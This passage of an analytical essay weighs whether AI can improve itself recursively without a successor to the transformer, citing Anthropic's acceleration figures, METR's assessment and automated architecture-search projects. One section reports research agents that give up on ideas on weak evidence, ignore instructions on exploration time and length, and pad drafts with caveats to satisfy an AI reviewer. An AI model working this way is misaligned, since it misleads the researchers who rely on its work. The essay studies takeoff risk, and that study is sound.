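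The same reader also noted that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched the score of two model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the computation, and that no obvious algorithm explained the difference. Byrnes answered that DeepMind had far better data, including about twenty times as much text from books. It is unclear whether the difference came from data or undisclosed methods.

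Data could explain much of the disagreement. Ho's own best guess is that the computation needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 times. He points out that this would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2 after almost six years, although their designs are not very different. He thinks better data explains most of the improvement. Part of it comes from distillation, in which a smaller model trains on the output of a larger one. An early example kept 97% of the larger model's abilities using 3% of the training computation.

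If so, both sides of the 2008 debate were partly right. Within architecture, one big change outweighs everything else, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. Across AI development, a lot of patient work on data, training and engineering also contributed, much as Hanson expected. Byrnes wants to know the size of the tail because he expects a new paradigm. If people quickly get close to the best that an approach can do, a new approach might also mature quickly. One reader drew nearly the opposite lesson for takeoff, arguing that if algorithms alone offer only modest gains, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might soon run out of improvements.

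### How sudden was it?

The number of years of ordinary progress that a gain is worth depends as much on the rate we call ordinary as on the size of the gain. The table below converts Ho and colleagues' estimate of 7.2 times and Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 77 times into years at each of three rates.

| Gain from the transformer | If algorithms halve the computation needed every 8 months | If algorithms improve 30% a year | If training computation grows 4.1-fold a year |
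|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2× | 1.9 years | 7.5 years | 1.4 years |
| 77× | 4.2 years | 17 years | 3.1 years |

The middle column uses Byrnes's rate for the years since 2018, which may not fit the years before the transformer. It still gives some idea of how exceptional the transformer was among architectural ideas. If other improvements were slow, the transformer was worth 7 to 17 years of them, depending on which estimate of its gain is right.

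The right-hand column is more relevant to takeoff because it concerns the capability of whole AI systems, which growth in computation was already improving quickly. Compared with that growth, the transformer was worth about one to three years of progress. The figure would be smaller if the comparison also included ordinary algorithmic progress. But Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it could also be too low, because the transformer gave developers a productive way to spend more on training and may have encouraged some of that spending. The gain also arrived over several years, as developers adopted the transformer, so the best systems never made the whole jump in a single release.

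### The record in other technologies

AI Impacts surveyed other technologies for sudden jumps in performance above the earlier trend. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled, with a threshold of ten years. The survey found ten events that clearly equaled more than a century of progress on at least one measure, including the first nuclear weapons, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain.

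We can't turn these counts directly into a probability for AI. The group searched for suspected jumps, so its collection contains more of them than a random sample of technologies would. A technology can also jump on one measure and barely change on others. The atomic bomb was a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram but a much smaller one in the cost of destroying a city. By the ten-year standard, the transformer counts as a discontinuity only if we take the larger estimate of its gain and compare it with slow progress in algorithms alone.

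Byrnes, who expects a sudden breakthrough in AI, concedes in *Foom & Doom 1* that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential, at least when the idea could have come many years earlier. His exceptions include Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat from 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Suitcase wheels are a good example because the idea was simple and people still took decades to adopt it, but they are weak evidence about a field where companies spend billions looking for improvements. His stronger evidence is the human brain, which shows that at least one powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

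Performance can also change almost continuously when the design changes sharply. Cars did not develop out of horses, but early cars were only modestly better as transport. A new kind of machine often starts out worse than the old one and takes over only after years of tinkering have made it slightly better. LSTMs and transformers have very different designs, but their records of performance look much more alike.

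### What models use in 2026

Transformers are still the dominant architecture. TheSequence's newsletter *Transformers or Not?* (June 2026) calls the transformer "the reference architecture for serious AI" and gives its smooth improvement with scale as the reason. The companies with the strongest closed models publish little about their designs, which limits what outsiders know about those models.

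Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, disclose much more. Many of these models are transformers with a mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 256 specialised sub-networks in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses eight of them for each token, plus one that is always active. It also saves memory by compressing the records that attention keeps for earlier words. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that DeepSeek-V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took about 31 million on more powerful chips. Data and engineering may explain part of that difference. Epoch AI adds that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at large scale.

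Mixtures of experts might therefore be a bigger change than they seem. Gundlach and colleagues assign them a fixed gain of about 2 times. Forethought cites two higher estimates, 7 times at 10²² operations and 20 times at 10²⁰, and in both the gain keeps growing with scale. These two estimates differ widely, but if either is roughly right, a modification to the transformer brought a substantial architectural gain and entered use without any obvious jump.

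Hybrid models depart further from the original transformer. Jamba, from AI21 Labs, combines attention layers with state-space layers of the Mamba type. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, both from autumn 2025, use linear attention in about three layers out of four and full attention in the rest. Linear attention and state-space layers carry a summary of fixed size from word to word, so processing long texts takes much less computation. They bring back part of the idea behind the LSTM in a form that suits parallel training.

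Hybrids complicate a wager between the AI researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush. Frankle bet that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like model" would still lead on most benchmark tasks in language processing, and Rush bet against it. In April 2026, traders on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a prediction market that copies the wager, gave Frankle's side a 64% chance. Forecasters on a similar Metaculus question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), put the chance at 98% in November 2025, though only 19 people had taken part.

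Some of the gap may come from uncertainty about what counts as a transformer. According to one Manifold trader, Rush said that a mixture of experts counts as long as the experts are transformers. Another trader asked about hybrids like Jamba and got no clear answer. A third had sold a bet against the transformer for a different reason. They had come to expect that AI researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on better reinforcement learning.

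## Must a new architecture come before recursive self-improvement can start?

Critics of language models argue that the models lack some abilities that scaling will not provide. If AI research depends on those abilities, people will have to find a new architecture before AI systems can take over the research. Others argue that most AI research is engineering, which current models already do well. Anthropic's progress over the past year is a partial test of these views, because the company now relies heavily on its own models in its research.

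### What language models may lack

The best-known critics are Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of networks with many layers), and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. LeCun argues that a system that learns by predicting text doesn't learn how the physical world behaves. He wants systems that can predict the results of their actions and plan accordingly. Marcus argues that neural networks do well on problems that resemble their training examples but fail unpredictably on others. A child who understands that adding zero changes nothing can apply the rule to a number she has never seen. Marcus thinks AI needs explicit rules of this kind alongside its networks.

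LeCun and Marcus disagree about how much of the present approach can be kept. According to Scott Alexander's blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), LeCun thinks the first AGI, meaning AI with the general abilities of a person, may still use deep learning but won't be a language model, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

Genewein and colleagues also count the inability to learn continually from experience as a gap. A person who joins a research team spends months finding out which experiments tend to fail there and whose results to trust. A language model can read notes about earlier work, but the notes have to fit within the text it can process at once, and reading them doesn't change its parameters.

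These criticisms are about general intelligence, and AI research is a narrower job. It takes place almost entirely in code, so a poor grasp of the physical world may not matter much. Developers can also get around frozen parameters, crudely, by training a new model every few months on records of what the last one did. Weakness far from the training data is harder to get around, because an untried architecture doesn't resemble earlier examples. But this weakness would stop self-improvement from starting only if most improvements to AI depended on ideas unlike those in the training data.

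### How much of AI research is insight?

Clark, in *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), argues that AI may not need radical new ideas to automate its own development. He describes AI progress as a cycle in which researchers take a system that works, scale up its data or computing power, fix what breaks and scale up again. Occasionally someone has an idea that makes the whole process much more efficient, such as the transformer or the mixture of experts, but most of the rest is unglamorous engineering. Clark thinks AI "cannot yet invent radical new ideas", and he accepts that it would improve more slowly without them.

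He gave at least a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He didn't expect this to happen in 2026, but he thought a smaller model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two.

Most of his evidence comes from tests that imitate parts of a researcher's job:

| Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
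| Reproduce a paper's findings from its published code (hardest tasks of CORE-Bench) | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| Build systems for past machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Speed up the training code of a small language model | 2.9× (May 2025) | 52× (April 2026) |

A human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up on the last of these tasks. AI systems did less well on PostTrainBench, a test of fine-tuning small models. In spring 2026 the best AI systems scored 25% to 28%, while versions fine-tuned by professional researchers scored 51%.

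In all of these tests, somebody else chose the problem and a program could check the answer. They support Clark's claim about engineering much better than they support any claim about original research. Clark admitted that his evidence of creativity was thinner. Mathematicians had given a Gemini model about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős. It produced 13 solutions, one of which they found mildly interesting. Clark also thought it a slightly bad sign that, ten years after DeepMind's AlphaGo surprised Go experts with "move 37", people still cited that move as the example of machine inspiration. The mathematical evidence has since improved. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, AI has now helped to settle a problem open for 87 years.

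Clark quotes Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration. That may fairly describe the effort in AI research, but Gundlach and colleagues credited most of the improvement in algorithms up to 2023 to a single idea, the transformer. If a company in 2016 had employed a tireless AI workforce that was brilliant at engineering but incapable of radical ideas, it would have ended up with excellent LSTMs but no transformer. It would also have had better data, cheaper training and faster code for its chips, which together make up a large part of the progress since then. Clark's argument is therefore a good reason to think that self-improvement can start without a new architecture, but a weaker reason to think it can finish without one.

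### How long would the wait be?

Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, but denies that this means AGI is far off.

Alexander compares the history of AI to an evolutionary tree. Today's chatbots all descend from the transformer, and more distantly from deep learning and the layered networks of the 1960s. AGI would branch off somewhere on this tree, and the further back it branches off, the longer we should expect to wait for it. He doubts that it would branch off before neural networks, because the human brain is a neural network.

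To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last. Suppose we are living at a random moment in the transformer's reign. The share of the reign that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If the transformer's present age is *a*, the chance of waiting more than *t* years for its replacement is

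$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{a}{a+t}$$

The transformer was nine years old in 2026. The chance of a comparable breakthrough within three years is therefore 3/12, or 25%, and the median wait is another nine years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the median wait for an advance of that size is 16 years.

| Years from 2026 | Chance of an advance as big as the transformer | Chance of an advance as big as deep learning |
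|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6% |
| 3 | 25% | 16% |
| 5 | 36% | 24% |
| 9 | 50% | 36% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 27 | 75% | 63% |

Alexander points out that a 25% chance of the transformer being replaced within three to five years is hardly a reason to relax. The formula also gives a 10% chance that nothing replaces it for 81 years.

These figures fit badly with Clark's forecast if a breakthrough has to come first. The formula gives an 18% chance of an advance as big as the transformer by the end of 2028, about two years away. If AI needed such an advance to build its successor alone, the chance of it doing so by then could be no higher than 18%. Someone who accepts both Clark's 60% and Alexander's 18% must therefore give at least a 42% chance that AI will build its successor alone by the end of 2028 without such an advance.

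The formula is a very rough guide because it uses only the transformer's age. It implies that the chance of a breakthrough falls over time, from 10% in the coming year to about 5% a year if nothing has happened by 2035. Yet the number of AI researchers is growing quickly, and AI may soon help them. Alexander replies that good ideas get harder to find as a field matures, that growth in the number of researchers usually offsets this, and that AI research has grown unusually fast. He therefore thinks the formula overestimates the wait. He may be right, although more researchers don't help much if most of them are refining transformers.

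The answer also depends heavily on the year we count from. Alexander's own list of landmarks includes human feedback in 2022 and reasoning at length in 2024. The median wait would be two years if the missing piece were only as big as reasoning, and 59 years if it were as big as the layered networks of 1967. We can't use the formula to work out how big the missing piece is, and LeCun and Marcus disagree about its size.

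A large breakthrough may also not provide the particular ability that is needed. For example, a new architecture could process long texts with far less compute but still leave models unable to learn after training. The wait for a particular ability may therefore be much longer than the wait for a large advance of any kind.

A new architecture also takes time to put to use after it is discovered. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, and Alexander thinks most of that time was spent building up computing power. Companies now have that computing power, so they could train the next architecture at full size much sooner.

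He also expects the leading AI companies not to risk much on alternatives while scaling still works. In the past, he says, new paradigms proved useful when extra scale stopped improving results under the old one. If scaling stops working, he expects progress to resume after a few months of confusion in which the companies try out existing proposals.

The caution he describes fits the modified transformers and hybrids that developers of open models have chosen, but the estimate of a few months of confusion seems optimistic. If a full training run takes about three months, a company that tested four proposals at full size, one after another, would need a year. Smaller trials in parallel would be quicker but could miss an architecture whose advantage grows with scale. AI systems that do research might also make companies less cautious, since cheap research labor lowers the cost of trying ideas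 that nobody urgently needs.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company also merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as it did from 2021 to 2024.

Producing eight times as much code doesn't mean doing eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models, estimated the effect on research output if each line were as good and as concise as before. In all the economic models he tried, coding agents alone would have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality is a big one, because AI can easily produce long-winded code.

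The amount of code also doesn't show who decided what to build. Anthropic has a closer measure, the share of AI development tasks that Claude "leads". Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development puts this share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. A critic's list in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* also gives the 26% figure. "Leads" is a generous word, since people still supervise the work in this category. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

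None of these numbers measures how much faster the models themselves are improving. Anthropic has a threshold for that, and has promised stricter precautions when its progress meets the threshold. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI rather than from extra chips or other inputs.

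In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this point. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document published with the model in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Anthropic had therefore not found a sustained doubling, but that estimate doesn't rule one out.

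### METR's assessment

In May, METR (2026) objected that an earlier Anthropic risk report relied on a small staff survey and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before automating all of it. Anthropic then gave METR's staff access to its internal data, which they worked with from 12 August to 29 October. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

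The team saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. It also interviewed about 15 people. Its main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

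After weighing the other evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks.

The speed-up is much harder to see from outside. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress stepped up once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Newer, unreleased models' test scores make that argument hard to defend. The speed-up was larger than several specialists expected, including some at METR. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

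METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. Combined with the 1.9 figure, that would mean AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. According to 80,000 Hours, the reasoning is that a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted.

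Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including much of the case for the 80% figure. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the redactions. He says revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would help other companies go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the research but finds it "hard to say exactly how much".

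The estimate could be too high or too low. METR warns that the index favors tasks with checkable answers, that causes other than AI may have contributed more than METR thinks, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison. But some growth rates have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much models improved in practical use.

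A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains that capability depends on training computation and on better methods, including architectures, that get more out of it. Suppose each has supplied one unit of progress a year, and computation keeps growing at its old rate. To double the total from two units to four, better methods must supply three units instead of one.

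Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labor and chips for experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor, so tripling the rate with the same chips takes nine times the labor. Cotra first estimates that it would take four to nine times the labor. She then raises her estimate to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

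In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model estimated their own gain at around 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers these polls very weak evidence, since people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Cotra's calculation is also sensitive to its assumptions. If labor mattered twice as much as chips, tripling the rate of discovery would take only about five times the labor.

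The Opus 5.5 system card may have been right when it came out, despite METR's figure of 1.9. The later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR got a higher number because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggests that the company had been too cautious about its own progress. METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

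Whether Anthropic has now met its twofold test depends partly on the baseline. The test uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, while METR compares recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If the fastest earlier stretch was 20% faster than the average for that period, a 1.9-fold speed-up would shrink to about 1.6-fold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's evidence makes a small effect from AI hard to believe, but it doesn't distinguish a 1.6-fold speed-up from a twofold one.

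### Which grades have begun?

The lowest grade of self-improvement, in which AI serves as a tool, has clearly begun without a successor to the transformer. Some evidence also suggests that better models give more help, which a feedback loop requires. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the 12-fold gain that staff reported was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. However, these figures come from the same weak polls. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also treats how close full automation is as a separate question from how strong the loop is.

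The middle grade, in which AI does most of the work and people direct it, has begun in programming but not in research as a whole. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. No AI can yet build its successor alone. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

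Some of this may not have happened on ordinary transformers. Anthropic doesn't disclose enough about its newest models to tell, and a hidden change of design could have been the breakthrough that helped start the acceleration in late 2025. But Davidson attributes part of the recent progress to reinforcement learning, which is a training method, not an architecture. The scores Clark collected also rose over 2024 and 2025 with models from several companies, which looks more like steady work on a familiar design than a switch to a new one.

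LeCun and Marcus could still be right about the highest grade. People at Anthropic still choose most of the research questions and make the most important contributions, and those jobs may need the kind of learning and originality that the two critics say current models lack. METR saw no significant bottleneck to further progress over the next twelve months, but its view changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident. If METR is right, by Alexander's reasoning the leading companies have little reason to look for a replacement for the transformer and will keep trying to automate the remaining jobs with the models they have.

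## Can AI systems discover new architectures?

AI systems have designed architectures that slightly outperform the human designs they started from, but no published AI design has had an effect comparable to the transformer's. Work on architectures can be divided into tuning, search and invention. In tuning, people supply the design, and the AI makes it run faster or finds better settings for it. In search, people define a range of possible designs, and the AI looks for the best ones. In invention, the AI conceives a design outside any range people had defined. The transformer was a human invention of this kind. Searching through arrangements of an LSTM's gates would never have found it, because a transformer doesn't carry the running summary that those gates control.

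### Tuning

Claude's 52-fold speed-up of the code that trains a small language model is an example of tuning. Anthropic tests every model it releases on this task. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and the result must pass a fixed set of correctness checks.

This is impressive programming, but it doesn't change the architecture. If the original code took 52 hours to train a small LSTM, the new code would take one hour and produce an equally good LSTM. Faster code, like extra chips, lets a developer move further along the same curve of performance against computation, whereas the transformer introduced a different curve. The size of the speed-up also depends on how slow the original code was.

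Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) works in a similar way. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in the training of its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by about 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so this was a real but very weak loop of self-improvement.

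*ArchAgent* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to "architecture" in another sense, the design of computer chips. It searches for better rules for choosing which data a processor should keep in its fast memory. Better rules might eventually make computers faster, but they wouldn't change the design of any neural network.

### Searching

Automated search for neural architectures is older than the transformer. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le trained one network to propose designs for another, using each design's test results as the reward. Some later methods saved computation by letting candidate designs share trained parameters, and others made new candidates from the best earlier ones. In all these methods, people chose the building blocks and the rules for connecting them, so the search could find a better arrangement of known blocks but not a new kind of block.

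Language models loosened this restriction because they can write code for designs that people haven't listed in advance. The best-known attempt is *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in July 2025 as "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery". Its system, ASI-Arch, works on linear attention, which takes less compute than standard attention and is used in hybrids such as Kimi Linear. ASI-Arch starts from DeltaNet, a human design.

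Three AI agents work in a loop. The first reads notes on earlier experiments, along with summaries of ideas from about 100 human-written papers, then proposes a change and writes the code. The second trains the resulting model and repairs the code if it crashes. The third compares the result with those of similar designs and writes notes for the next round.

ASI-Arch tried 1,773 designs as very small models, each with 20 million parameters and trained on a billion tokens of text. Of these, 1,350 beat DeltaNet. The team tested about 150 of them at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art. It then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The project used about 20,000 chip-hours, which is very little for a large AI company.

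The gains were small. DeltaNet averaged 51.04% across 14 accuracy tests, and the best of the five finalists averaged 52.01%. Xu and colleagues point out that this gain over DeltaNet is nearly three times that of Mamba2, a strong human design, but the two designs' scores differ by only about 0.6 percentage points. In the same comparison, Gated DeltaNet, which people designed as an improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points lower than DeltaNet. Differences of this size may therefore be mostly noise, and a search that picks five designs out of 1,773 will tend to pick lucky ones. The finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the tests that had guided the search, but by only 0.29 points on new ones.

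The finalists also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed about 1.4 to 2 times the memory. In the same chip time, DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more text, which might have canceled much of their advantage over it.

Critics also objected that a third of each design's score in the original paper came from another language model's opinion of it, so a well-written description could help a mediocre idea. They also disputed the paper's claim to have found a "scaling law" for discovery, which was based on the number of successful designs rising steadily with the number of experiments. Running more experiments can produce more successes even if the designs aren't getting better. The abstract of the current version no longer claims a scaling law.

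ASI-Arch searched an unusually wide space of designs, though Xu and colleagues present it as an escape from spaces that humans define. It had no fixed menu of blocks, but people still chose the family of designs, the baseline, the reading list and most of the scoring. The team had a language model trace where the ideas came from, and it attributed 51.7% to human papers, 38.2% to ASI-Arch's own experiments and 10.1% to original thinking. Among the 105 best designs, the share attributed to original thinking was only 6.6%.

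One of ASI-Arch's rules could have discarded a breakthrough. It rejected any design whose loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that a bug was giving the model access to the words it was supposed to predict. That is usually the right explanation for such a large gain, but a system meant to find the next transformer would need some way to check whether the gain was real.

Several similar systems followed in 2026. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends the loop to training data and training methods. It reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105 successes for architecture, so that part is probably the same experiment rather than an independent confirmation. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) found that a language model's proposals improve a design quickly and then stop helping, but ordinary automated search can then improve it further. The language model also defines which designs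 the search can consider, which is a step beyond choosing from options listed by humans.

Liu, An and colleagues (2026) report the strongest of these results in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*. They used a team of 16 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each with written guidance from a different discipline, such as dynamical systems or Bayesian filtering. The agents could change how the model stores and retrieves information from earlier text, but not its depth, width or other main parts. The agents made 80 attempts and trained 63 designs at 150 million parameters.

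Their best design adds a vector to Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent human design that stores information in a matrix. The vector supplies the same background information whatever the model is looking up. When the vector and matrix together make a wrong prediction, the vector adjusts first and the matrix corrects the remaining error. This change adds hardly any computation, unlike ASI-Arch's changes.

At 1.3 billion parameters, the new design beat Gated DeltaNet-2 in every category of test, but its lead had narrowed on three of the four measures that Liu and colleagues used at both sizes:

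| Lead over Gated DeltaNet-2 | 150 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (perplexity) on Wikipedia text | 3.1% lower | 1.9% lower |
| Prediction error (perplexity) on story passages | 4.4% lower | 1.6% lower |
| Finding facts hidden in long texts | 4.0 points higher | 0.4 points higher |
| Common-sense questions | 0.3 points lower | 1.9 points higher |

In most of these figures, the advantage shrinks at the larger size, whereas the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

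### Inventing

Language models learn a great deal about existing architectures in training, which helps them search for designs but may limit their ability to invent new ones. In *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn that the designs language models propose often follow a narrow set of patterns from the models' training data. The researchers therefore use an ordinary algorithm to set the broad direction of their search and a language model to fill in details.

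In *Another Blueprint In The Wall*, Khadangi (2026) came closer to asking for an invention by having six types of model from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind imagine a future architecture, in ten separate sessions each. Most of them drew similar designs, with a lasting internal state, a memory, specialist parts and a way to check answers and decide when to stop. The models may have found a good idea independently, or learned the same fashionable ideas from the same literature. Either way, we can't tell from the diagrams whether the design would work.

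Novelty is also hard to measure. *From Memorization to Creativity* (Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte, 2026) reports that a language model generated 455 "unique" image-recognition networks. The uniqueness filter checked how much their code resembled earlier code, but two programs can look very different and contain the same idea. All 455 networks belonged to a familiar family, so this was another search among known kinds of design.

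*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about open-ended research. It gave AI agents the main questions, neither of them about architecture, from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents could not look up the results, and the papers' own authors graded the agents' work. One question was whether developers can separate and adjust a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The other was how to make an alarm that goes off when a model for tables of data becomes less accurate because the new data differ from the examples it learned from.

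Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 to spend on model use, credits for chips and full access to the web. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashed servers. They also surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to deal with a software bug and other practical matters, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing.

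The authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were sensible and close to their own early ideas, and found a few minor results interesting. But one author called the experiments "bizarre", and another objected that the agent tried a few signals, failed, and concluded that no such signal could work.

The agents gave up on good ideas too soon. The agent studying personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The one designing the alarm rejected six approaches on weak evidence in its first 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, though it had more than 100 hours left. When its own AI reviewer kept rejecting its drafts, it added caveats. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent and forgot instructions about how long to explore and how long the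 paper could be.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software for running agents. The model made many of the same mistakes, but it used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days and found a more realistic dataset.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the authors knew an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approaches, which they had spent months developing. But the agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same objections, so bias alone is unlikely to explain the rejections. The team discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. It could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited that model's abilities in AI research. Newer models may also do better.

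An agent that brought the same habit to architecture research would reject many good designs after one weak result on a small model, since some designs show their advantage only at larger sizes.

Agents do much better when someone gives them a score to improve. Anthropic gave several Claude agents a problem in AI safety, how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computation. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, so the agents were searching only for a method. The method they found did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

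Anthropic also has some evidence that Claude's research judgment is improving. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and had Claude models suggest a next step for each. Another Claude, which was shown how the work had turned out, rated the suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 51% of cases for the best model from November 2025 and 64% for the best model from April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, these figures don't show that Claude has better judgment than its researchers.

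Developers can score a new architecture by how well it predicts text, but they also have to choose the right score. When Liu and colleagues told their agents to improve only text prediction, the winning design predicted story passages much better than the winner of the main search, but it did worse at common-sense questions and at finding information in long texts. Tests on a small model also can't measure abilities that would appear only in a large one.

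### The cost of testing a design

AI systems need very little computation to propose a design, but testing it requires training a model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each training token. In ASI-Arch, a search run with 20 million parameters and a billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, and a run at the project's largest size takes about 975 times as many. The entire search of 1,773 designs therefore needed less training computation than two of the five final tests.

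In the project by Liu and colleagues, one large run used about as much compute as 58 small ones, or nearly as much as the whole search. But even their large models had less than 1% as many parameters as GPT-3.

Suppose a company sets aside 10²⁵ operations for testing architectures. The number of designs it can test depends on how large the tests are:

| Computation for each test | Designs the company can test |
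|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ operations (roughly an ASI-Arch search run) | 100 million |
| 10²⁰ (roughly ASI-Arch's largest run) | 100,000 |
| 10²² | 1,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 10 |

An AI workforce could propose a hundred times as many designs, but the company could still test only ten at full size.

One way to search is to test every design on small models and promote the best, as ASI-Arch did. Only about one in nine of its designs that beat DeltaNet went on to the next stage. A design whose advantage grows with scale, like the invented one that reached a 140-fold gain at 10²⁴ operations, could easily be rejected at this step.

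A better approach would be to test each design at several small sizes and look for a growing advantage. In the same example, tests at 10¹⁷, 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ operations would show gains of 1.1, 2.2 and 4.4 times. Together they would use about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the company could test some 900,000 designs. The real limit may therefore be much less strict than the last row of the table suggests. But real measurements are noisier than this, each design needs suitable settings at each size, and a trend across small models may not continue in larger ones. The company would still need compute-intensive tests to confirm its best candidates.

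### Does insight have to come one step at a time?

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that adding more AI researchers would not speed up invention. Each breakthrough depends on understanding the one before, so insights have to come in sequence, while routine work can go on in parallel. The argument borrows Amdahl's law from computing, which gives the greatest possible speed-up from dividing work among N workers:

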